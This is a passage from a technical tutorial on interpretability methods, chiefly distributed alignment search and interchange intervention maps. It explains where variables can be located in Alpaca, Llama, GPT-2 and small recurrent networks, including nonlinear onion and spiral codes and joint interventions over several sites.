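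The day is still present at its own token after layer 4, but changing it there no longer affects the output because no later layer retrieves it. Feucht and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. They used probes, which are simple models trained to predict a value from a hidden state, and recovered the circular arrangement of the weekdays at the day's own token across layers. But swapping the state at that token stopped working after about layer 17. A site map therefore shows where a change can still affect the output, and a model may hold the same information at many other sites.

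In practice, bands often pass through intermediate token positions. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained a single direction at every layer and template position in four models, using sentences from fifteen languages. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "The man near the cabinet is", where the subject determines the form of the verb. The strong effects moved in several steps, from early positions in early layers, through middle positions in middle layers, to the final position in late layers. They measured changes in log odds, so their results support the expected shape of an IIA map but give no IIA values.

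Some variables should produce no band because the network doesn't store them. In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained small networks to output as many response tokens as they had seen demonstration tokens. Recurrent networks and two-layer transformers were both more than 99% accurate. The recurrent networks, which pass one hidden state from token to token, stored a running count. The transformers recomputed the total from the input tokens at every step, so they have no stored running count to find.

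### Where success is almost automatic

Before the first layer, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token. Copying the whole state from the source is the same as replacing the word in the prompt with the source's word. If the variable is which word appears there, the swap succeeds in any model that answers the edited prompt correctly. The result shows only that the model can do the task, which the researcher already knew.

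At the last token in late layers, the swap replaces the answer. If the target is the source's own answer, copying the whole state there produces the target regardless of how the model computed that answer.

Researchers can make both ends more informative by choosing pairs on which these trivial edits fail. Wu and colleagues give an example from their price task, in which Alpaca must say yes only if an amount lies between two prices:

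| | Price bracket | Amount | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.50 to 7.50 | 1.50 | no |
| Source | 3.50 to 8.50 | 9.50 | no |

The variable is whether the amount is above the lower price. It is true in the source, and the base's amount is below the base's upper price, so the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. Retyping the source's amount into the base prompt would give "no", because 9.50 is above 7.50, and so would copying the source's answer. Only moving the variable's value gives the right output. On many other pairs, one of these trivial edits would also give the right output, so the score at either end depends on the mix of pairs.

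### The Alpaca map

All four algorithms that Wu and colleagues tested solve the price task perfectly, so Alpaca's answers are not enough to determine which one, if any, it uses. Two compare the amount with each price. One of these has a variable only for the lower-price check, and the other has variables for both checks. The third computes the midpoint between the prices and checks whether the amount is close enough to it. For prices of 3.50 and 8.50, the midpoint is 6.00 and the amount must be within 2.50 of it. The fourth stores the two prices as a unit and compares the amount with them in the final step.

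The researchers set the two prices $2.50 to $7.50 apart, because Alpaca made too many errors outside this range. They tested layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 at the tokens from the amount onwards. For each combination of layer and token, they did three training runs with different seeds, using 20,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. One run took about an hour and a half on a single A100 GPU.

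Interchange intervention accuracy peaked at 0.90 and 0.86 for the two hypotheses with price checks, and at 0.70 and 0.72 for the other two. The hypotheses with price checks had high scores in early layers at the earlier tokens and in late layers at the last token, with few elsewhere. The other two had weak scores at every layer and token position.

Those weak scores may be an effect of the colour scale, which starts at the random-rotation baseline of about 0.60. A subspace that only pushes the model towards the more frequent answer scores about 0.66, so it would look slightly successful at any site.

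The most interesting site is at token position 75 and layer 10, in the middle of the map. Position 75 comes shortly after the amount, and its scores were higher than those at all earlier tokens. Scores dropped at positions 76 to 79, which Wu and colleagues call "bridging tokens", and rose again at the last token. The researchers conclude that Alpaca has fully extracted the checks around position 75 and later copies them to the last token. This copying is the jump in the six-layer example, where attention skips the tokens in between.

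The map is too coarse to show exactly which layer the extraction happens at. The nearest layers tested on either side of layer 10 are 5 and 15, so the best layer could be anywhere between them. Position 75 at layer 10 also scored 0.83 for the two checks, slightly below the map's maximum of 0.86, so some other cell apparently scored higher. Scores this close are hard to rank because a score near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.01 with 1,000 test examples, and each cell shows the best of three seeds.

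A larger gap in the sweep affects the two weak hypotheses. The prices come before the amount in the prompt, but the sweep starts at the amount, except for one control token just before it. Alpaca could compute the mid-point or store the bracket at the instruction tokens, and attention could retrieve it from there. The low scores of 0.70 and 0.72 are evidence against these variables at the tested sites, but provide little evidence about the rest of the prompt.

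### Testing the map on changed prompts

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the learned subspaces still worked when the prompt changed. For each test, they also correlated the new map with the original.

| Prompt | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket used in training, 5.49 to 8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New bracket, 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
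| Unrelated sentence added in front | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Answers "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Answers "True" and "False", without the top three layers at the last token | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The two bracket tests use the lower-price check, and the others use both checks.

The new bracket is a demanding test because it lies almost entirely below the old lower price of 5.49. A subspace that encoded whether the amount exceeds 5.49 would mark nearly every amount in the new bracket as too low, so the high score rules out a fixed threshold of this kind. The subspace could still carry the amount itself, which later layers could compare with whichever price the prompt gives. Only pairs like the one with 1.50 and 9.50 dollars distinguish these two possibilities.

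GPT-4 wrote the added sentences, which had nothing to do with prices (for example, "Koalas start each day with a long nap"). They shift every later token to a new position. The alignments still worked, so "position 75" is best understood as a place in the template, a little after the amount, rather than a fixed index.

In the most informative test, Wu and colleagues trained the subspaces on prompts that asked for "yes" or "no" and tested them on prompts that asked for "True" or "False". The scores held up at most layers and positions but fell in the top layers at the last token. A subspace there had probably learned the direction that makes Alpaca say "yes", which doesn't help when the right word is "True". Wu and colleagues describe this as a late fusion of the answer words with the working representations. When they left out the top three layers at the last token, the correlation rose from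 0.87 to 0.92 and the highest IIA remained 0.83. The best transferred score therefore comes from a site outside those layers at the last token, where success is less automatic.

A correlation compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their level, so a map with all its scores halved would still correlate perfectly with the original. The highest IIA does measure level, but it can come from a single cell, so it doesn't show the pattern. Together, the two figures are reasonable evidence that the checks hold when the wording changes, at least within this one task.

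### A finer sweep in Llama

Feucht and colleagues obtained finer-grained results for Llama-3.1-8B by measuring both before and after the MLP in each layer. They first tested all layers and token positions on their questions about weekdays, months and hours, using 4,096 pairs per task. In these tests they copied whole hidden states, which requires no training. The results suggested that the model computes its answers at the last token, so they ran DAS only there.

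The weekday map closely resembles the six-layer example. The day can be swapped at its own token until about layer 17. The offset reaches the last token at layer 15. Copying the whole last-token state at layer 15 from "two days after Monday" into "five days after Thursday" made the model answer "Saturday", which is Thursday plus two, in 81% of cases. From about layer 18, the same kind of copy made it give the source prompt's answer, "Wednesday".

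Copying the whole state at the last token cannot isolate the day, because the offset is already there when the day arrives and the copy moves both. DAS can separate them, and just before the MLP of layer 18 it swapped the input and the offset independently with high accuracy in the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, accuracy for the input month fell by about 80 points, and DAS could now swap the answer.

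The useful window for intervening on the day at the last token is therefore very short. Attention in layer 18 seems to move the day to that token, and the MLP of the same layer combines it with the offset. A sweep that tests only whole-layer outputs could miss most of this window, and one that tests every fifth layer could miss it completely.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit addition at layers 7, 15, 23 and 31, with two token positions for each. Intervening at the best of these eight sites produced the exact predicted answer for 1 of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) in one version of the model and 8 of 64 (12.5%) in another. This negative result is clear evidence against a usable carry at the selected site, but the tested layers are eight apart, so the search could have missed a carry that was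 available for only three or four layers.

Feucht and colleagues also distinguished the variable from the final answer, using a test similar to the one with "True" and "False". They copied the result subspace from questions about hours into plain addition problems. Copying it around the middle layers made the model output the raw sum, which would be 28 for ten hours after 18:00. Copying it in later layers made the model output the hour on the clock, which would be 4. Both swaps change the output predictably, but by the later layers the subspace holds the final answer instead of the raw sum.

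Other studies sweep the layers at a single position. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* tests whether models choose a pronoun by tracking who used it, by repeating the most recent one or by following a stereotype about an occupation. The researchers ran Boundless DAS at every second layer, always at the token where the model answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, all three mechanisms scored best at layer 8 (0.78, 0.78 and 0.74). The researchers note that two mechanisms can score alike because they predict the same pronoun on many of the pairs, so the shared peak is weak evidence for a shared site. A sweep at the answer token also cannot show where the information was before it reached that token.

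The best layer can be an unreliable summary of how accuracy varies across layers. For OLMo-2-7B, one table in the paper lists best layers of 14, 14 and 16, and another lists 8, 6 and 0. Plotting accuracy at every layer would show whether one layer clearly stands out or many score about equally well.

### A peak does not locate the computation

In the six-layer example, an intervention after layer 4 can swap the answer, although the model doesn't compute it until layer 5. The last token already holds both the day and the offset after layer 4, so copying both is enough to change the output. Every later site also works because the residual stream carries the result forward. Small differences in training could determine which of these sites scores highest.

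Likewise, a site in Alpaca that scores well for the check against the lower price could hold the result of the check, or it could hold the amount and the price before the model has compared them. BERT's word-entailment subspace was an example of the second case, since it contained the identities of the two words.

To locate a computation, researchers need to find a component where interventions on the computation's inputs stop working and interventions on its result start working, and then interfere with that component. Feucht and colleagues found this change at the layer-18 MLP. When they set the 28 neurons they had identified there to zero, accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they instead set all the MLP's other neurons to zero, accuracy fell only to 86%. These results are much more direct evidence of where the computation happens than an IIA of 98% would be.

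A learned swap can also succeed at a site that the model hardly uses. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared single DAS directions with whole-state swaps across 18,221 cells, from maps of 78 tasks in six small models. They measured how far each swap moved the output towards the source's answer. DAS moved it significantly further than the whole-state swap did at 16,489 cells. At 4,300 of the cells, DAS had a significant effect but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even together with one other part of the sentence. The median DAS effect at these cells was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, but one in ten exceeded 43%.

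In one example, a movie review contains the words "I cherished it". Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B had about 10% of the effect of replacing the whole input, while copying only a single DAS direction had 86%. With the model's attention weights fixed at their values from the base run, the effect of the DAS direction dropped to 9%. The direction had mostly worked by increasing later layers' attention to the verb, which received little attention from those layers in the normal run. A DAS map would therefore show the sentiment at the verb long after the model had moved most of it to other positions.

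This affects accuracy maps too. DAS had a larger effect than the whole-state swap at 16,489 cells, and at 8,800 of these its accuracy was also significantly higher, with medians of 0.33 and 0.16. Comparing the DAS map with a whole-state map would reveal such cells, provided that the target is the source's own answer. Wu and colleagues did not publish a whole-state map for Alpaca, and Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test Alpaca, so it is unclear how much this affects the Alpaca map.

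### Why the rank must match across maps

The number of dimensions needed to represent a variable can differ between sites. Near the output, a yes-or-no answer fits into one dimension. Earlier in the network, the same information may exist only as an amount and a price, which can take up several dimensions. A map made at rank 1 would show the late site but miss the early one, while a map made at rank 16 might show both. Two researchers who studied the same network with the same input pairs could therefore disagree about where a variable first appears if they used different ranks.

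Tanyel and Ayvaz found that rank can determine whether a learned subspace outperforms the whole state at a single site. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with one of twenty names. In every model, the best single direction they found at the last hidden state moved the output less than copying the whole state did. From rank 16 upwards, DAS moved the output more than copying the whole state did in every case.

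Boundless DAS learns a subspace width for each cell in the map, so one cell may use several hundred dimensions while its neighbour's window has closed and uses none. These differences are harder to notice because the colours show only accuracy. A second map of the widths would show whether a bright cell is better aligned or just wider.

Feucht and colleagues plot results for larger subspaces on hours and addition than on months and weekdays, so the heights of curves from different tasks are less comparable. The rise and fall within each curve is still meaningful because the rank stays the same from layer to layer. Choosing the best rank separately for each cell would add the same bias as picking the best seed.

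Boguraev and colleagues avoid these problems by using rank 1 everywhere. A rank-1 subspace could miss a variable that needs more dimensions, but the risk is small for grammatical number, which is either singular or plural.

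## Variables that no linear subspace holds

A search can fail at every rank and site because the network encodes the variable nonlinearly. For DAS, this means that the network uses the variable, but no swap of a linear subspace changes it without changing anything else. A variable that merely needs several dimensions, such as a month placed on a circle, does not count as nonlinearly encoded.

The definition also differs from what a linear probe measures. For example, a yes-or-no variable might put the hidden state on an inner ring for "no" and an outer ring for "yes", with both rings in one plane. A linear probe fails because no straight line separates the rings. Swapping in the source's component in that plane still transfers the source's answer, because it moves the hidden state to the source's point on the ring.

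Curved arrangements can mislead for a similar reason. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model whose hidden states lie along a curve. Pushing a state in a straight line drove the model's predictions far from the intended distribution, while moving it along the curve kept them much closer. This doesn't rule out a linear subspace that holds the variable, because a swap copies a point that already lies on the curve.

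### Three values in one number

Suppose a hidden state is a single number, h = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃, where each x is +1 or −1. The network recovers the values in order by repeated thresholding. The sign of h gives x₁, because the other two terms add up to at most 0.75 in magnitude. Subtracting x₁ leaves a number whose sign gives x₂, and subtracting 0.5x₂ from that leaves 0.25x₃, whose sign gives x₃.

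The researcher wants to swap x₂ alone and counts a success only if all three outputs are right. In one example, the base is (+1, +1, −1), so h = 1.25, and the source is (−1, −1, +1), so h = −1.25. The target is (+1, −1, −1), which the network would store as h = 0.25. Leaving the state at 1.25 gives the base's sequence and copying the source's −1.25 gives the source's sequence, so both fail.

A nonlinear map can first separate the terms. Thresholding splits the base into 1, 0.5 and −0.25, and the source into −1, −0.5 and 0.25. Replacing only the middle term gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, as required. Over all pairs of base and source, the scores are:

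| Edit | Output | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 | all three values from the base | 50% |
| Rank 1 | all three values from the source | 25% |
| Separate the terms, then swap the middle one | x₂ from the source, the others from the base | 100% |

A one-dimensional state allows only rank-0 and rank-1 interventions. The rank-0 intervention succeeds when the two inputs agree on x₂, and the rank-1 intervention succeeds when they agree on both x₁ and x₃.

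A single threshold on h decodes x₁ perfectly, x₂ in at most 75% of cases and x₃ in at most 62.5%. Yet swapping x₁ alone also gives an accuracy of 50% at rank 0 and 25% at rank 1. A linear probe can therefore decode a variable perfectly even when no subspace swap can isolate it.

The code is still linear in the sense that h is a weighted sum of the three variables. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation and distinguish it from linear accessibility, which means that a linear probe can recover each variable. Linear representation makes it possible to edit a variable in the toy state by adding a constant to h. When x₂ is +1, subtracting 1 from h changes x₂ to −1 and leaves x₁ and x₃ unchanged. Choosing the constant requires knowing the old and new values of x₂, whereas a subspace swap requires neither.

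### Repeating a sequence from memory

The assumption that variables have linear subspaces is related to the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers only some. It lists counterexamples to the strong version, including one from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024).

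Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks to repeat sequences. A network read one to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then a start symbol, and had to output the same tokens in order. Each token it output became its next input. The network can carry information from reading to repeating only through its state after the last input token, so that state has to hold the whole sequence.

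The researchers trained five networks at each of six hidden sizes, from 48 to 1,024, on a million sequences. On 5,000 new sequences, the networks of size 48 repeated 95% without error, those of size 64 repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated practically all.

The researchers first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own linear subspace. Positions may need different numbers of dimensions, since every sequence has a first token but few have a ninth, so they learned the ranks during training. Their variant of DAS learns a rotation and a table that assigns each rotated dimension to one position or to none. They used the Gumbel softmax because it supplies approximate gradients for all-or-nothing choices like these assignments.

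Each test pair started from a target sequence such as "b d a c", with about half of its positions chosen at random, for example the first and third. The base had random tokens at those positions and matched the target elsewhere, while the source matched the target at those positions and had random tokens elsewhere. Swapping the subspaces for the first and third positions should make the network output "b d a c" exactly.

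This worked at sizes 512 and 1,024 but not at smaller sizes. The researchers then tested whether the networks store pairs of neighbouring tokens. Pairs suit a network that receives its own output as input, because it can look up the token it has just produced and output that token's partner next. Each token belongs to two pairs, so changing one token means swapping two subspaces. They changed only one token at a time, because swapping two subspaces for each of many tokens would have replaced most of the state. Pairs explained the networks of size 256 and about half the cases at size 128, but almost nothing at sizes 48 and 64.

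### The onion code

For the smallest networks, Csordás and colleagues looked at the gates that control how new input enters the state. At each step, the network computes

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t

where u_t is the proposed new content, z_t holds gate values between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In the network of size 1,024, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, which set some coordinates aside for each token. In the network of size 64, all gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered more faintly than the one before.

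This led to their third hypothesis, that the direction of a token's contribution encodes its identity and the magnitude encodes its position. They call this an onion representation. The output layer picks the token with the largest magnitude. The network then receives that token as input and subtracts its contribution, so the output layer can pick the next one. This is the same repeated thresholding as in the toy example, but with vectors instead of single numbers.

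They also built a small model that stores tokens this way by design, with each token at 0.4 times the scale of the previous one. Any ratio below 0.5 makes a token's scale larger than those of all later tokens combined. All five training runs of this model reached perfect accuracy.

A short derivation shows why no subspace works for a pure onion code. If the token at position j contributes s_j e(token_j), a swap with projection P gives

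h_new = h_base + Σ_j s_j P[e(source_j) − e(base_j)]

To change "a" into "b" at position 2, P must keep the difference between their vectors. P then keeps the same difference at position 1, where the scale is larger. A subspace that can change any token at position 2 therefore also changes the tokens at every other position.

To test the hypothesis, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token at a time with the edit

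h_new = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where s_j = gγʲ + βj + b

The learned parameters are one vector e for each token and four vectors, g, γ, β and b, shared by all positions. The table gives the mean accuracy over five networks of each size.

| Hidden size | One subspace per position | One subspace per neighbouring pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
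| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The replacement token matches the old one by chance in about one case in 30, so an edit that does nothing would score about 3%. A stricter control, fixing γ and β at 1 to remove the learned decay, reduced accuracy to 21%.

The last column is not strictly an interchange intervention accuracy, because the onion edit is given the names of the old and new tokens, whereas a swap has to get the new value from the source run. The researchers show that the two are equivalent if a probe first removes the tokens from the state one by one. Their probe was 97% accurate at size 64.

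The onion edit also works well on the large networks, which do have linear subspaces, so its success alone does not identify a nonlinear code. The evidence for a nonlinear code at sizes 48 and 64 is that the onion edit works where both linear searches fail. Because each coordinate has its own learned scale, the edit can change a token's direction from one position to the next. The results therefore show that a token's contribution changes smoothly with position, but not that only its magnitude changes.

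At size 256, a linear probe decodes the sequence with 89% accuracy, but swapping single positions has only 18% accuracy. The network seems to store each token as part of two pairs, so a probe can read the token but a swap cannot easily change it alone. By the definition above, this network encodes pairs linearly and single tokens nonlinearly.

A failed search can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable. Lee and colleagues give an example from a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the player or the opponent reached 99%.

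### Phonemes in English words

Random sequences lack the regularities of language. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (October 2026), Momeni, Fried and colleagues tested the onion code on a network that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words. The words were represented as sequences of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from an inventory of 42. The network is an LSTM, a recurrent architecture whose state consists of a hidden vector and a cell vector, here with 128 numbers each.

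Momeni and colleagues measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change shrank at later positions, as the onion code predicts. Its size stayed flat across positions in three untrained networks, so training had produced the decline. But the direction of the change also varied with position, and the same phoneme pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones.

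They therefore proposed a spiral code, in which a phoneme's contribution shrinks and rotates the later it appears in the sequence. Like the onion edit, their edit adds a scaled difference between two phoneme vectors, but it also groups the 256 coordinates into 128 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. Their baseline was the subspace search of Csordás and colleagues, with subspaces for single positions or for two neighbouring positions. Each edit changed one phoneme and counted as a success only if the whole sequence was right.

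| Edit | English word to non-word | Non-word to English word | English word to English word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace swap, single positions | 0.000 | 0.102 | 0.568 |
| Subspace swap, neighbouring pairs | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.704 |
| Onion edit | 0.631 | 0.901 | 0.994 |
| Spiral edit | 0.723 | 0.927 | 0.996 |

Both additive edits beat both subspace searches in all three settings. The linear searches fail less completely than in the small repeat networks, reaching 57% and 70% when both words are English, perhaps because the network can complete a familiar word even after an imprecise edit. The spiral edit works better on sound sequences that occur in the training words. Its accuracy on non-words rose from 72% to 87% when the researchers excluded targets containing three-phoneme runs absent from those words.

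The spiral edit's scaling function has 896 parameters and the onion edit's has 1,024, so extra parameters do not explain the spiral's advantage. Adding the rotation to a steadily shrinking scale raised accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72, but adding it to the onion scale lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.62. The size of the advantage is less certain, because starting the phoneme vectors from the network's own input embeddings raised the spiral's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.81, a gain about as large as its lead over the onion edit.

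A rotating code lies between the onion code and separate linear subspaces. If each position's direction were perpendicular to all the others, each position would have its own subspace. In this network, neighbouring positions share much of their direction, so a swap at one position disturbs the next. Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network and suggest testing whether the angle between neighbouring directions grows with network size.

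They also analysed recordings from human auditory cortex, where the response to a phoneme was smaller the later it came in the word. This evidence is correlational, and they could not test for the rotation in these recordings.

### How a nonlinear code appears in a sweep

A nonlinearly encoded variable should score low at every rank and every site, even though the full state carries the information. A simple nonlinear map whose form the researchers predicted in advance should succeed.

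Testing every rank and site guards against using a subspace that is too small or swapping in the wrong place, such as the last layer of the equality network. The site matters even inside an LSTM. When Momeni and colleagues edited only the hidden vector, accuracy was 0.000, but editing only the cell vector worked almost as well as editing both.

In a recurrent network, it is easy to show that the state carries the information, because the output phase has no other access to the input. A transformer can retrieve a variable from earlier token positions, so a low score at one site may only mean that later layers read the variable elsewhere. Copying the whole state at that site can help determine whether this is the case. If the full copy does not transfer the variable, the failure of smaller subspaces there is not evidence about how the variable is encoded.

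The nonlinear map needs a form fixed in advance because, as Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025, sufficiently flexible maps can align almost any network with any algorithm. The onion edit is far more constrained, and it beats the linear search with fewer parameters. At size 64 it has 2,176 learned numbers, which make up 30 token vectors and four scaling vectors of 64 numbers each. The linear search has 2,656 parameters, of which 2,016 are for the rotation and 640 are for the table that assigns dimensions to positions.

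Csordás and colleagues arrived at the onion hypothesis only after two linear hypotheses failed on the smallest networks. But they derived its form from the gates before they tested the edit, and the same few scaling vectors had to fit all nine positions.

### Could the linear search have missed a subspace?

The low scores could still reflect a failed search instead of a missing subspace. Csordás and colleagues answer this objection with control networks of the same architecture and size that did not see their own output while repeating. Without this feedback a network cannot peel off one token at a time, so the onion code is of no use to it. The results at size 64 were:

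| Network of size 64 | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion edit | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees its own output | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Does not see its own output | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

The pair search finds a linear code in a 64-dimensional state when the network has learned one, so the state's small size does not explain the search's score of 0.01. At size 128, the single-position search also scores 0.01 with feedback and 1.00 without it. The control cannot prove that the search would find every linear code, but it makes a general failure of the optimiser unlikely.

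The linear probe results support this reply. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local optimum, yet the probe recovered only 1% at size 64. A small neural network probe recovered only 4%. Tokens with their own linear subspaces would normally be much easier to read.

The reply is weaker at size 48, because the control network does not learn the task well and the pair search scores only 0.18 on it. The evidence for an onion code at this size is the onion edit's 83% accuracy and the networks' similarity to those of size 64.

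Csordás and colleagues suggest that the onion code arises because space is limited, since separate directions for 30 tokens at nine positions would require 270 directions in 64 dimensions. Garg and colleagues give this idea some theoretical support by proving that the number of dimensions needed for linear decoding grows almost with the square of the number of features present at once, whereas the number needed for nonlinear decoding grows only roughly in proportion. But the control networks of size 64 repeated the sequences perfectly with a largely linear code. Limited space may favour the onion code, but networks need feedback to use it.

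Momeni and colleagues report no comparable control for their subspace search, and two features of its design may have lowered its scores. A penalty discouraged the search from assigning dimensions to positions. The source sequences also had random phonemes outside the positions under test, although the network had learned only English words. The researchers checked that the network could repeat every base and target but mention no such check for the sources. Their stronger evidence is the measured geometry and the success of the additive edits on the same state.

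There is less evidence for language models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear maps substantially improved on earlier results in locating variables, but a higher score from a more flexible map does not establish that the model encodes the variable nonlinearly. The carry in two-digit addition, where DAS scored only 65% on Llama-3.1 8B, is an example.

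Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, confirmed that a rotation fails to align the carry in this model. When they added a general linear map on two of the rotated dimensions, the alignment succeeded. But deleting those two dimensions only reduced the model's addition accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8%. The model may be able to compensate for the deletion, but the result gives little reason to think that the richer map had found the carry the model uses.

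## Variables spread over several layers or positions

A search at a single site can also fail because no one site holds enough of the variable to control the output. A joint intervention addresses this by swapping several sites in the same run. Whether it is needed depends on how the network spreads the variable.

Several sites may each hold a full copy of the variable. If later layers read only one copy, swapping that copy succeeds and swapping any other has no effect. If later layers combine the copies, the unedited copies can outweigh the edited one.

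Alternatively, each site may hold only part of the variable. A single-site swap then combines one part from the source with the remaining parts from the base. The shallow transformers that Grant and colleagues trained to count work this way. Each demonstration token contributes +1, each response token contributes −1, and the network ends the sequence when the sum reaches zero. A swap at one token can change only that token's contribution to the sum.

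A variable may also move from site to site, as the weekday did in the six-layer example. A single-site swap works if the researcher picks the right position for the layer, and it fails at tokens that the variable skips, such as the bridging tokens in Alpaca. A joint swap is necessary when the transfer from one position to another is spread over several layers. Suppose layers 4 and 6 both copy information about the day to the last token. After layer 4, a swap at the day's own token changes only what layer 6 copies, and a swap at the last token changes only what layer 4 copied, so the researcher has to swap both positions to change both.

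### Majority vote and exclusive-or

Suppose three positions each hold a copy of a binary variable, and the output follows the majority. If the base holds 0 and the source holds 1, replacing one position's value with the source's gives (1, 0, 0), and the output is still 0. Replacing two gives (1, 1, 0), and the output is 1, as the algorithm predicts.

Suppose two positions hold one bit each, and the variable is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ. The base holds (0, 1), so its variable is 1, and the source holds (0, 0), so the target output is 0. Replacing only the base's first bit with the source's leaves (0, 1), so the output stays at 1. Replacing both bits gives (0, 0) and the correct output.

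| Swap | Three copies, majority vote | Two bits, exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One site, any rank | 50% | 50% |
| Two sites | 100% | 100% |

In the exclusive-or network, a single-site swap succeeds only when base and source agree on the other bit. Neither higher rank nor a nonlinear alignment map can help, because the new state at a position can depend only on the base and source states at that position, which give no information about the source's other bit. In the majority network, two positions still hold the base's value whatever the researcher writes into the third, so the majority does not change.

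With these two spread codes, copying the whole state at one site fails, and adding sites helps. This distinguishes them from a nonlinear code at a single site, where the site's whole state carries the variable and the right nonlinear map can swap it.

The choice of pairs can hide the difference. If every source has the same second bit as its base, swapping the first position of the exclusive-or network gives 100% accuracy. Pairs of prompts that differ in a single word can have this effect.

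Swapping a single site can change the output even when other sites hold copies of the variable. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that when sites are redundant, swapping any one of them can flip the output even though deleting any one of them does not. In its example, the base's score is 1 below the threshold for the other answer. Deleting one site raises the score by 0.5, which is too little, but swapping in the source's value raises it by 1.5. High interchange intervention accuracy at one site therefore does not rule out copies elsewhere.

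### The price of more sites

A joint search has more freedom to fit its training pairs, because using m sites instead of one raises the number of free parameters from k(d − k) to k(md − k). For k = 256 and d = 768, this is about 131,000 parameters for one site and 1.1 million for six.

The larger state can also contain the inputs that the network will later use to compute the variable, as BERT's word-entailment subspace did. In the exclusive-or network, the joint swap has 100% accuracy even if no layer has computed the exclusive-or yet.

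Even a rank-1 joint swap can move a sum at a layer where no site holds it. Suppose one position stores a number X along a single direction, another stores Y in the same way, and a later layer adds them. The joint state (X, Y) is (2, 5) in the base and (6, 3) in the source. The researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal, the direction in which X and Y increase equally. The source differs from the base by (4, −2), and the part of that difference along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the new state is (3, 6). Its sum is 9, the same as the source's.

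No choice of pairs would reveal this, because the later layer responds exactly as it would to a stored sum. Checking whether X can still be swapped alone is more informative, since this is possible in this network but not in one that has merged X and Y and discarded their separate values.

For other variables, such as the carry in two-digit addition, well-chosen pairs do help, because copying both numbers gives a different answer from copying only the carry. Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry at the end of the second number and at the end of the prompt, but only at one position at a time. Their low score on Llama-3.1 8B may therefore also be due to the carry being spread over several tokens.

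### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 small

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) searched for partial sums across all the tokens of a layer. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. A prompt of the form "X+Y+Z=" has six tokens, so the joint state at one layer has 4,608 dimensions.

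At every layer, they trained a single subspace of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions within this joint state. They repeated the search for seven candidate variables: each number, each sum of two numbers, and the total. If the base is 4+2+8 and the source is 3+9+7, replacing the base's X+Y (the sum of its first two numbers) with the source's should produce 12 + 8 = 20.

The results were similar at all three ranks. At rank 256, interchange intervention accuracy changed over the layers as follows:

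| Layers | Variables that the search could swap |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | X, Y and Z separately, with high accuracy; the total, perfectly |
| Between 4 and 11 | X+Y and Z better than the other parts, but imperfectly; the total, perfectly |
| 11 | Only the total, perfectly |

Pîslar and colleagues infer that the early layers do no addition, the middle layers gradually compute partial sums, and the addition is complete by layer 11. They attribute the lead of X+Y over the other partial sums to the fact that the model, at the token for Y, can attend to the earlier token X but not to the later token Z.

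The perfect score for the total shows how a joint swap can include the inputs. Each number has ten possible values, so nine directions at its token are enough to distinguish them. Before the first layer, all three numbers therefore need only 27 dimensions, which fit even in the rank-64 subspace. The researchers call the total a trivial hypothesis because it doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

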